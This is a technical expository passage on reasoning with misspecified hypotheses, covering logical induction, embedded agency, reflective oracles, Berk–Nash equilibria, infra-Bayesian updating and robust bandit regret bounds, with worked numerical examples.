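The market can also add hypotheses after the data are in, which Bayes' rule can't do. Trader k joins on day k with a small allowance and no credit for trades it might have made earlier. This resembles giving the 0.6 coin a weight of 0.1 from now on, instead of recomputing its posterior from the first toss. However, the algorithm doesn't invent new ideas in any interesting sense, because it works through a list of all possible traders that was fixed at the start.

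### Whether it replaces Bayesian epistemology

Richard Ngo argues that logical induction is a major step toward a formal account of how science works. An ideal Bayesian has the truth among its hypotheses from the start, whereas scientists often lack any hypothesis that explains their data. Ngo compares the traders in logical induction to scientific theories because most haven't been considered yet, each can cover just its own subject, and several can be right at once. For instance, nobody faults the law of conservation of energy for not predicting the half-life of tritium.

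Ngo also identifies gaps in the comparison, one of which concerns old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and Einstein's explanation of the discrepancy counted heavily in favour of general relativity. A new trader earns nothing for explaining facts that the market has already priced correctly, whereas a Bayesian who had listed the theory from the start would give it full credit. Ngo places scientific practice between the two, because scientists give a theory some credit for explaining old data but worry that its inventors designed it to fit.

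A trader could close part of this gap by applying Bayes' rule to all the past data and betting according to the result. Old evidence would then affect its bets, but the trader would still have to earn its influence from later trades.

A trader's wealth also doesn't measure how true its theory is. If a trader with a mostly correct theory divided its money among a hundred traders with slight variants of that theory, each would be about as accurate as the original but have a hundredth of the money. A trader that agrees with the market earns nothing, however accurate the market is. The starting allowances are largely arbitrary, since the proof works with any positive weights that keep the firm's total loss finite. Ngo notes that scientists can correct one mistake in a theory while keeping most of the credit for its earlier successes, and suggests letting traders invest in one another or give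 their money to improved versions of themselves.

In logical induction, traders can bet on any combination of sentences, and plausible worlds must obey classical logic. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, concludes that the framework can't be used as evidence for classical logic or classical probability, because it gets both by assuming classical logic. Sam Eisenstat has developed a version based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false. In that version, the prices of a sentence and its negation don't have to add up to $1.

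John Wentworth asked whether a reasoner could meet the criterion without resembling a market. He proved that every logical inductor's prices are the prices of some market containing all the polynomial-time traders. The proof adds a trader that takes the opposite side of everyone else's combined trades. Because the other traders can't exploit the prices, their total gains are limited, so a finite budget covers the extra trader's losses. Markets are therefore a general way to represent logical inductors. We learn less from the proof about how a particular inductor works, because all its knowledge could be in the extra trader.

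### Guarantees without deadlines

The theorems don't constrain the prices on any particular day. If someone set every price to 0 on day 23, the market would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from one bad day. A reasoner therefore can't tell from the criterion alone whether to trust today's prices.

No program can calculate a general deadline for learning either. Suppose one could calculate, for every provable sentence and every tolerance, a day after which the price would stay within that tolerance of 1. Someone could then find out whether any given sentence was provable by searching for a proof while checking its price against the deadlines. If the sentence were provable, the search would eventually find a proof. If not, its limiting price would be below 1, by non-dogmatism, so the price would eventually miss a deadline. This procedure would decide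 provability in arithmetic, which no program can do.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To check a single set of prices, the market maker considers every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false. With 300 sentences, that is 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The market maker may also have to check a huge number of price sets before finding one that works. Garrabrant and colleagues present the algorithm as a theoretical ideal, like Solomonoff induction. They suggest testing whether a simplified version, with a limited subject, fast traders and approximate prices, would work in practice.

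Finally, a logical inductor produces probabilities but doesn't choose actions. It doesn't select which questions to work on either, so someone who needs an answer to one mathematical question has no obvious way to focus its computation there. Using its probabilities to make decisions is also a problem, because an agent that runs a fixed program may need to consider what would happen if the program produced an output that it doesn't produce. That supposition is logically false, so its probability goes to 0, and the theorems don't guarantee sensible probabilities for what would follow from it.

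## Agents that are part of the world they model

When an agent acts, its choices affect what it later observes, whereas forecasting a coin toss doesn't change how the coin lands. The agent also has to predict its own behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent embedded, and misspecification may be unavoidable for it.

### Why the class may never contain the world

The argument combines points from *Embedded Agency* and from an interview that Vanessa Kosoy gave to the podcast AXRP:

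1. The agent is part of the world. Its memory and calculations are physical events that can affect what it later observes.
2. An exact model of the world must therefore include an exact model of the agent, with all its hypotheses and the work of updating them.
3. The agent can't hold or run such a model. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a fully detailed self-model would be as big as the whole agent. Kosoy puts it in terms of computation. The agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so it needs more computation than any one of them, and none of them can be a full model of the agent.
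4. The agent can also act against a prediction of itself. If it looks up what a hypothesis predicts it will do and then does the opposite, the hypothesis is wrong.

Demski and Garrabrant compare the last step to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road to prove the map wrong.

One reply to the third step is that a world with simple laws could have a short description that covers everything in it, including the agent, just as a program can contain its own complete source code. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a small agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions. But an agent using Bayes' rule needs the probability that a hypothesis gave to each observation. If it can't calculate that probability, it doesn't know how much to change its confidence in the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is true. Its uncertainty is then logical, like uncertainty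 about a distant digit of π. It could still work out and test a few consequences of the true laws, but it would then be learning from a partial model.

The fourth step applies only to agents that defy predictions. An agent that ignores forecasts of its own behaviour, or goes along with them, doesn't make them false. The problem is most serious in competition. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who learns what the opponent expects has good reason to do something else.

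Another reply is that an approximate model may be good enough. The regret bound supports this for forecasts, since it holds even if no hypothesis is true. Demski and Garrabrant answer that there is no similar guarantee for actions. Their example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which forecasts by Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI's forecasts do nearly as well as those of any computable predictor, but the known results about its actions assume that its environment is in the hypothesis class. No program can compute AIXI's behaviour, so a world containing another AIXI is not in that class.

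Kosoy argues that a Bayesian agent is dogmatic about complexity. It can work only with hypotheses simple enough to compute, so it is certain that the world is that simple. Some guarantees survive if the world eventually settles into a stable statistical pattern, but Kosoy considers this unrealistic. Bayes' rule doesn't ensure that the errors in the closest hypothesis are harmless for the decision at hand, though an approximation can be good enough in a particular case, as when a straight line gives an engineer the right size of beam.

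### The grain of truth problem

The difficulty is easiest to study when the rest of the world is another agent of the same kind. Suppose Alice and Bob play the same game repeatedly, and each has a prior over the strategies the other might use. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if each prior gives positive probability to the other player's actual strategy, and both players respond optimally to their beliefs, they learn to predict each other. Their play then approaches a near-Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. The condition on the priors, called a grain of truth, is the game-theoretic version of realizability.

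The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about strategies in the class. Small classes with this property are easy to find. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a chosen round, if it has one, or until another player defects, and then defects permanently. Whatever Alice believes about when Bob will defect, her best response is to choose a round of her own, so it is also in the class. But she can't represent any other fact about how Bob plays.

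The obvious larger class contains every computable strategy. To predict Bob, Alice runs Bob's program, which runs Alice's program to predict her, and neither calculation ever finishes. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that if the strategy that learns well against everything in a class lies outside that class, then when one player uses it, the other faces a misspecified problem. John Nachbar, and separately Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved that under conditions that seem reasonable, no class can work.

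### How far reflective oracles solve it

In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way to avoid the infinite loop. A reflective oracle, which Kusum's predictor uses, answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

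This freedom to randomise removes the contradiction in step 4 of the embeddedness argument. Consider a program that asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies:

- If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be false.
- If the oracle always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the answer would again be false.
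- If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. At that threshold any answer is allowed, so nothing is inconsistent.

Alice can now find Bob's probabilities without running his program. She asks about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and halves the remaining range with each question.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this idea in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) to build a class that includes worlds containing other, equally powerful Bayesian agents. Wyeth and colleagues extend the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, with a class that contains every computable strategy and also the optimal strategies for players with suitable beliefs about the class. One example is matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Players who care little about future rounds end up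 choosing heads and tails unpredictably and about equally often, although Bayes' rule doesn't require them to randomise.

If the players don't know what game they are in, ordinary Bayesian play may explore too little, so Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling. Each player draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and draws again. With this method, the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response approaches 1.

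The impossibility results don't apply because the new class doesn't meet their conditions. Foster and Young's proof adds a small random amount to each payoff, so the players are almost never exactly indifferent between two actions. They therefore have no reason to randomise and can't converge to the equilibrium of matching pennies. Wyeth and colleagues reply that arbitrary real-valued payoffs fall outside their class, and that the oracle can make the values of two actions exactly equal. This is a valid answer to the theorem, but it means convergence can depend on exact ties.

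A more serious limitation is that all the players must use the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can give different answers about programs that never finish. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for players in general, but think it may be reasonable for members of a common culture, parts of a single mind, or an agent predicting itself.

Several later papers apply these ideas to self-prediction. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), each hypothesis is a whole universe that includes the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. With a reflective oracle, the hypothesis class can contain the true universe. The agent's choices then also count as evidence about similar agents, so in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to do whatever it does, and it cooperates.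 *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a more direct version of AIXI that uses one universal distribution for both actions and observations. The paper has both positive and negative results about this approach, which researchers had usually assumed without proof would fail.

Kusum shows that an oracle-based predictor's hypothesis class can consist of exactly the hypotheses that are computable from its own forecasts. The predictor can therefore consider anything that someone could build by reading its predictions.

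Researchers disagree about whether the grain of truth problem is solved. Wyeth and colleagues describe their result as a formal and general solution, while Kosoy and Pathak write that finding a general and natural class remains an open problem despite the progress with reflective oracles. Wyeth and colleagues showed that a large, self-consistent class exists, but a program can only approximate the oracle, and separate agents have no obvious way to agree on which oracle to use. Researchers don't yet know how agents with limited computing power could have a grain of truth about one another.

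### A wrong belief that confirms itself

Acting causes trouble even when there are no other agents to predict. Suppose a seller with no costs sells 10 − p units on average at price p. The best price is 5, which brings in 25. The seller wrongly believes that raising the price by 1 reduces sales by only half a unit, so every hypothesis in the class has the form

expected sales = a − 0.5p

and the seller learns only the value of a. Each estimate of a leads to a price, and each price leads to a new estimate:

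1. Under hypothesis a, expected revenue is p · (a − 0.5p), which is highest at p = a. The seller therefore charges its current estimate of a.
2. At price p, average sales are really 10 − p. The value of a that fits them is 10 − p + 0.5p, or 10 − 0.5p.
3. The price stops changing when p = 10 − 0.5p, which gives p = 6.67.

If the seller starts at a price of 5 and fits a to all its past sales, then without noise its prices are 5, 7.50, 6.88, 6.77, 6.73 and so on. Revenue settles at 22.2 instead of 25.

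At a price of 6.67, the seller expects to sell 3.33 units and on average does, so more sales at that price can't reveal the error. The seller has no reason to try a price of 5, because it expects that price to bring in only 20.8. If it regularly tried other prices, its forecasts would be wrong, but Bayes' rule still couldn't correct the slope, because every hypothesis has the same slope.

For a forecaster who only watches, the closest hypothesis depends on the class and the true distribution. Here it also depends on what the agent does. The closest value of a is 7.5 if the seller always charges 5, and 6.67 if it always charges 6.67. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a steady state for agents in this situation. A strategy σ, which may choose among actions at random, is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief that meets two conditions:

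- The strategy is optimal given the belief.
- The belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses θ that minimise

K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) · KL(true outcomes of x ‖ outcomes of x under θ)

where σ(x) is the probability of taking action x. The second condition adapts Berk's theorem about convergence to the closest hypotheses, by weighting each action's divergence by how often the agent takes it. With several players, both conditions apply to each of them. A Nash equilibrium has the same first condition but requires the beliefs to be correct.

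The seller's price of 6.67 is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo prove that such an equilibrium exists whenever there are finitely many actions and outcomes and the hypotheses meet mild conditions. They also prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

Beliefs can stay wrong even if the agent keeps trying every action. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises good performances and criticises bad ones, but each student's next performance is independent of the last. Students who have just done badly usually improve and those who have just done well usually get worse, whatever the instructor says. The instructor's hypotheses leave out this regression to the mean and attribute every change to the feedback. If performances follow a standard normal distribution and the instructor criticises everything below average, criticism seems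 to raise the next performance by 0.8 standard deviations and praise to lower it by the same amount. In equilibrium, the instructor therefore criticises some above-average performances too.

An agent can still choose the right action when its hypothesis class is wrong. Suppose a worker's tax rate rises with income. If the worker assumes that the tax on an extra dollar equals the average rate, they work more than is best for them. If they instead fit a straight line with an intercept to their tax bills, and the random variation in their income is normally distributed, the slope equals the expected tax on an extra dollar near their usual income. They then choose the right amount of work, although the line is wrong at other incomes.

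### When beliefs and actions cycle

Behaviour may never settle if each action produces data that support a hypothesis under which a different action is best. Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a second seller, who can charge only 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price is better, bringing in 68 rather than 20. These averages lie on the line 42 − 4p, where p is the price, but the seller considers only intercepts from 33 to 40 and slopes from 3 to 3.5.

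If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting line is 40 − 3p. It predicts sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so the seller should switch to 10. If the seller always charges 10, every line that fits predicts revenue of more than 50 at a price of 2, so the seller should switch back. So neither price can be a steady state. Yaw Nyarko described a special case of this problem in 1991.

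The only Berk–Nash equilibrium is a mixture in which the seller charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36. The closest line is then 40 − 3.33p, which makes both prices seem equally good, each with expected revenue of 66.7. Unlike the first seller's forecasts, this seller's remain visibly wrong. The seller expects to sell 33.3 units at the low price, where average sales are 34, and 6.7 at the high price, where average sales are 2.

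### Agents who suspect their own models

These agents never consider that all their hypotheses might be false. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent that does, and whose concern depends on how well its hypotheses have fitted the data. The agent updates by Bayes' rule but evaluates each action cautiously. For each hypothesis q, it calculates

the minimum over distributions p of: expected payoff under p + KL(p‖q)/λ

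and then averages the results using its posterior. This is like facing an opponent who can replace q with a worse distribution, at a cost that rises with the distance from q. A larger λ makes this cheaper for the opponent, so λ measures the agent's concern. In the version that Lanzani recommends, λ is proportional to the average gap in log-likelihood between the best hypothesis and the best fit from a much wider set of distributions:

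λ = (average gap per observation)/c

One of Lanzani's examples is an agent that can bet a dollar on heads, bet a dollar on tails, or stay out. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.9 and 0.4. A Bayesian converges on 0.4, bets on tails and loses an average of 20 cents a round, although staying out would cost nothing. For the cautious agent, the average gap approaches 0.081, the KL divergence from the true coin to the 0.4 model, so λ approaches 0.081/c. Betting on tails looks worse than staying out once λ exceeds ln 1.5, or 0.405, so the agent stops betting if c is below 0.2. It avoids the loss but doesn't discover that betting on heads would win an average of 20 cents a round.

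If a misspecified agent's behaviour settles, where it can end up depends on how quickly its concern, λ, responds to a persistent misfit. If λ fades to zero despite the misfit, the agent reaches a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as an agent without doubts would. If λ grows without limit, the agent guards against the worst distribution that its hypotheses don't rule out entirely. With the recommended rule, it ends up between these extremes.

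Lanzani defends the recommended rule by proving that, with a suitable c, it gives the agent nearly the payoff it could guarantee itself, and nearly the best payoff when some hypothesis is almost right. The result requires one hypothesis to be closest to the truth whatever the agent does. In some problems, rules that respond much faster or more slowly can't provide both guarantees.

Concern can also produce cycles. Lanzani describes a central bank whose models leave out the extra variability in inflation that an aggressive policy causes. When the bank is aggressive, its models fit badly, so its concern rises and it becomes conservative. Its models fit well under the conservative policy, so its concern fades and it becomes aggressive again. If c is small enough, neither policy can be a steady state. Lanzani connects this to cycles that economists have documented in actual monetary policy.

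This kind of caution wouldn't help the seller who charges 6.67. The seller's early forecasts were wrong, but they count for less and less in the average as accurate forecasts accumulate. Lanzani proves that when some hypothesis perfectly fits the results of the action the agent settles on, the agent's concern about misspecification disappears and it acts as an ordinary Bayesian would.

### Robots that learn preferences from corrections

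Robotics researchers have faced the same problem with machines that infer what people want. In 2018, Andreea Bobu, Andrea Bajcsy, Jaime Fisac and Anca Dragan studied a robot arm that learns from a person who pushes it while it moves. Each of the robot's hypotheses gives weights to a short list of features, such as the distance between the table and the cup the arm is carrying. If the person pushes the arm away from a laptop, the push may also raise the cup. If the list has no feature for laptops, a robot that treats its list as complete will infer that the person wants the cup higher.

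Bobu and colleagues let the robot estimate how well its hypotheses can explain each push. The robot assumes that people choose corrections with probability proportional to

e^(−β · cost)

where the cost depends on the person's preferences and on the effort of pushing. The robot estimates β by comparing the actual push with the easiest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. If the person made a lot of extra effort that the features can't account for, β is low and the robot changes its beliefs only slightly. A low β works much like a low learning rate, but the robot sets it separately for each correction, so it can still learn quickly from a push it understands.

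Low confidence keeps the robot from drawing the wrong conclusion, but the robot still doesn't learn about laptops. A clumsy push can also look the same as a push made for a reason the robot can't represent. In 2021, Bobu, Marius Wiggert, Claire Tomlin and Dragan addressed the missing feature with a method called Feature Expansive Reward Learning. When its confidence is low, the robot asks a person to guide its arm from places where the missing feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to places where it is weak. The robot learns the new feature from these movements and adds it to its list, which enlarges the hypothesis class.

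The robot asks for help only if its hypotheses fit badly. If the most direct way to move the cup away from the laptop were always to raise it, "keep the cup high" would explain every push, and the robot would stay confident. Like the seller, it would notice its mistake only when something changed, for instance when someone put the laptop on a shelf.

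## Planning for the worst case a hypothesis allows

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, starts with incomplete hypotheses, whereas Lanzani's cautious agent starts with complete ones and guards against distributions close to them. Each infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set, as in Kosoy's earlier work on forecasting. It can fix some probabilities and leave others open, including those that depend on things the agent can't model, such as itself or the people around it.

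The theory also has a rule for choosing actions, which logical induction lacks. The agent scores each plan by its lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set, then picks the plan with the highest score. Decision theorists call this maximin choice.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. One slot machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change every round for unknown reasons. A Bayesian needs a prior over them, and different priors favour different machines. A maximin agent compares the lowest probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4, and always plays the second machine.

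The argument for using the worst case is that if the true distribution is in the set, the agent can expect at least the value it calculated. Planning for the best case would not guarantee this.

### A plan the agent abandons

Worst-case planning has a problem when the agent learns something. Suppose an urn, of the kind Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets $1. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black and gets $1 if the bet is right.

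Suppose the agent chooses a plan before the draw. If it plans to bet on red, it wins if the ball is red or yellow, which has probability 1/3 in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls. If it plans to bet on black, it wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has probability 2/3 whatever the proportion of black to yellow. The agent therefore plans to bet on black.

Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately. If all 60 unknown balls were black, red has probability 1/3 and black 2/3. If all 60 were yellow, the ball must be red. The lowest probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent switches to red.

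The plan already covered this case, but the agent abandons it for a bet that, judged from the start, has half the plan's guaranteed value. Beforehand, the agent would have paid up to 33 cents to prevent this switch. An update rule is dynamically consistent if it never causes such reversals.

Updating each hypothesis separately discards two facts about the all-yellow urn. The news "not yellow" was only a third as probable under it as under the all-black urn. The all-yellow urn was also harmless to the original plan, because a yellow ball would probably have been drawn and won the dollar.

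### Keeping the value of what didn't happen

Kosoy and Appel's repair replaces each distribution with a pair (m, b). The measure m is a probability distribution multiplied by a scale factor, so it needn't add up to 1. The offset b is a fixed amount of value. If f(x) is the payoff in outcome x, its value under the pair is

Σₓ m(x) · f(x) + b

An infradistribution is a set of such pairs that meets some technical conditions. A plan's value is its lowest value under any pair in the set. In an ordinary credal set, every member has a scale of 1 and an offset of 0.

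When the agent learns that the outcome is in some set L, it updates each pair as follows:

m becomes m restricted to L

b becomes b + Σ m(x) · g(x), summed over the outcomes x outside L

Here g(x) is what the agent's plan would have earned in outcome x. For the urn, g is $1 for a yellow ball. The two extreme urns are enough to find the worst case:

| After "not yellow" | All 60 black | All 60 yellow | Worst case |
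|---|---|---|---|
| Measure on red | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| Measure on black | 2/3 | 0 | |
| Offset | 0 | 2/3 | |
| Value of betting on red | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Value of betting on black | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent now keeps to its plan. This requires the offsets as well as the scaling, because with scaling alone the worst cases would again be 1/3 for red and 0 for black.

The rule works in general because a plan's expected payoff has two parts, one from outcomes in L and one from outcomes outside L. The update moves the second part into the offset and leaves the total unchanged. Every way of continuing the plan therefore has the same worst case after the news as before.

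Finally, the agent rescales all the values so that a payoff of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere is worth 1. This doesn't change which plan is best. If the set contains only one distribution, the rescaling removes the offset and divides by the probability of L, which gives Bayes' rule. In Aryal and colleagues' simulations of four bandit problems, the agent with a single pair behaved exactly like a Bayesian.

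The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993. Infra-Bayesianism's contribution is to combine such beliefs with a theory of learning.

Consistency makes the best bet depend on payoffs in a case the agent knows didn't occur. If a yellow ball had paid nothing, both offsets would be 0 and the same agent, with the same evidence, would bet on red. The agent can't update without knowing its payoffs, so its beliefs depend on its goals, as they did in Vassend's account of priors. A designer who judges the agent by its results over all the cases it might face can accept this, but it is harder to defend to someone who has already heard that the ball isn't yellow and only wants to win this bet.

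### Worlds that predict the agent

The worst-case rule can also represent a world that predicts what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or also take a transparent box containing $1. The opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty.

In what they call the Nirvana trick, Kosoy and Appel put both possible predictions into one hypothesis and add a fictional rule that the agent receives an infinite reward if the prediction is wrong. An infinite reward is never the worst case, so the agent plans as if the prediction will match its choice. Taking one box is then worth $10 and taking both is worth $1.

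Aryal and colleagues tested a version with an imperfect predictor, using a model in which the prediction depends directly on the agent's policy. Their agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy a was above 55%, where 10a exceeds 10(1 − a) + 1. They told the agent the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the experiment did not test its ability to learn.

### Robust bandits and their regret

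Learning theorists often study choice through bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several "arms". Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, extends them to partial hypotheses. Later papers call these problems robust bandits. They work as follows:

1. An adversary secretly picks a true hypothesis h from a class that the learner knows. For each arm x, h(x) is a credal set of distributions over outcomes.
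2. In each round, the learner picks an arm x.
3. The adversary picks any distribution in h(x), and may use everything that has happened so far to decide.
4. The learner sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution and receives a known reward r(x, y).

The benchmark is the best reward per round that someone who knew h, but not the adversary's choices, could guarantee:

V = maxₓ min over P in h(x) of the expected r(x, y) under P

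regret over T rounds = T · V − expected total reward

For the two slot machines, V is 0.4. Suppose the first machine actually pays with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner who always plays the second earns about 400 and has no regret by this definition, although always playing the first would have earned about 700.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) give a reason for using this seemingly lenient benchmark. Comparing the learner with the best action in hindsight can make the unavoidable regret grow exponentially with the number of steps in the problem. Measuring regret against the worst-case value avoids this exponential growth.

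The benchmark also becomes stricter as the class grows, because several partial hypotheses can be true at once. If the class also contains the hypothesis that the first machine always pays with probability at least 0.65, a learner with low regret against every hypothesis must eventually average about 0.65.

### Learning at the √T rate

For a family of problems with linear structure, Kosoy gave an algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a regret of about 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. Appel and Kosoy improved the bound, making it proportional to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of the dimension squared. They also covered robust reinforcement learning in episodes, where the learner passes through a series of states and then starts again. Their bound for T episodes grows like √T, while the best earlier one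 grew like T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. However, the new bound grows faster with the number of states, so it is better only when there are enough episodes.

The learner forecasts with a simulated prediction market, in which each hypothesis has a bettor who profits from forecasts that violate it. Kosoy's earlier market for incomplete models worked in much the same way but gave no rate of learning. For this learner, with 1,000 hypotheses, there is a 99% probability that the squared Hellinger distances between the forecasts and a true hypothesis's credal set add up to at most 12.2, however many rounds there are. Hellinger distance runs from 0 to 1.

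The market needs one more bettor, a pessimist. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, the actual average is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor has nothing to gain by correcting it, even though the learner is expecting too much. The pessimist profits whenever rewards fall short of the forecast, so its bets push the forecast down.

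The learner chooses an arm at random, with probabilities set so that, for each hypothesis not yet ruled out, it either earns close to what that hypothesis guarantees or collects evidence against it. Appel and Kosoy prove upper and lower bounds. Where accurate forecasting is possible, these bounds determine which classes can be learned with regret that grows like T raised to some power below 1. Appel and Kosoy don't try to make the computation fast.

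### Where the computation becomes intractable

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak showed that a polynomial-time learner can achieve regret of about √T in one linear case. The arms are points in one ball, the outcomes are points in another, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis is a list of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. The equations must meet a geometric condition that keeps their solutions from barely touching the edge of the outcome ball.

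The learner keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of arm and average outcome that it has reason to think possible. A simpler version of the algorithm works in blocks of rounds:

1. Find the arm with the best worst case among the outcomes in the ellipsoid, and play it throughout the block. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some arm, play that arm instead.
2. Average the outcomes. If the result is outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it.

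The ellipsoid starts small and leaves out many bad outcomes, so the learner's estimates are optimistic. If the adversary produces outcomes that were left out, the learner finds out and expands the ellipsoid. These expansions happen only about ln T times. The learner doesn't need to know about bad outcomes that the adversary never uses.

With fixed-length blocks, this gives regret of about T^(2/3). Kosoy and Pathak proved this bound mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T. The √T version ends a block as soon as the outcomes differ enough from what the ellipsoid allows. No learner can improve on the √T rate by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case with the same limit.

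Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. One replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. Another allows the arms to fill a general polytope, and a third allows the equations to contain products of the arm and the outcome. In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is hard. Partial hypotheses therefore don't necessarily make an agent's calculations easier, even though they are simpler to state than complete ones.

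### A bandit with a trap

Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian learner for small problems and tested it on two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, that is all it has to learn. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm can also, with small probability, bring a loss of 1,000.

All the agents used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better. The Bayesians also had a prior probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian had no such prior and planned for whichever kind of world was worse. The regrets below are relative to someone who knows the true world. The Bayesian results are for the agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

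| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

These figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe at each pull of the trapped arm. Each such pull then earns 9.6 less on average than a pull of the other arm, so a median regret of 9.6 means one pull. The Bayesian with the wrong prior typically pulled the trapped arm more than 60 times. In the safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian typically pulled the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds, giving up 0.4 each time.

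The experiment tests a wrong prior, not a wrong hypothesis class. The Bayesian's class included both kinds of world, so the problem was realizable. A single catastrophe would prove to the Bayesian that the world was risky, but by then the Bayesian would already have lost 1,000.

A less extreme prior would also have prevented the failure. Once an agent knows which arm is better, pulling it has the higher expected reward only if the probability of a risky world is below 4%, since 10 × 0.04 = 0.4. A Bayesian who started at 50% should therefore avoid the trap about as well as the infra-Bayesian, and give up about as much reward in safe worlds. The results support caution when a rare loss is very large, but they don't show that this caution requires partial hypotheses.

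### How pessimistic the agent has to be

The 39.6 illustrates the most common objection to maximin choice, that it sacrifices too much to avoid unlikely harms. The theory can reduce this problem by giving prior probabilities to the partial hypotheses and averaging their worst cases. Suppose an agent gives 95% to a hypothesis under which plan A guarantees 0.6 and plan B guarantees 0.4, and 5% to a hypothesis that rules nothing out, under which neither plan guarantees more than 0. Plan A is then worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 and plan B is worth 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, so the agent picks A. If it instead took the worst case over both hypotheses, both plans would be worth 0 and it would have no reason to prefer either.

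An infra-Bayesian therefore needn't prepare for every disaster it can imagine. But the theory doesn't determine which uncertainties get probabilities, so someone has to decide. In the trap experiment, the researchers didn't assign a probability to the world being safe, so the agent planned for a risky one. By the robust-bandit definition of regret, it did nothing wrong in the safe worlds, because its assumptions guaranteed only about 0.3 per round.

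### What low regret doesn't rule out

Low regret against a list of partial hypotheses can also allow foolish behaviour. Suppose an agent's hypotheses only limit how probable a 1 can be in any round. Seeing a 1 gives the agent a loss of 10, seeing a 0 gives no loss, and pressing a useless button adds a loss of 1. The agent presses the button for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and then stops forever.

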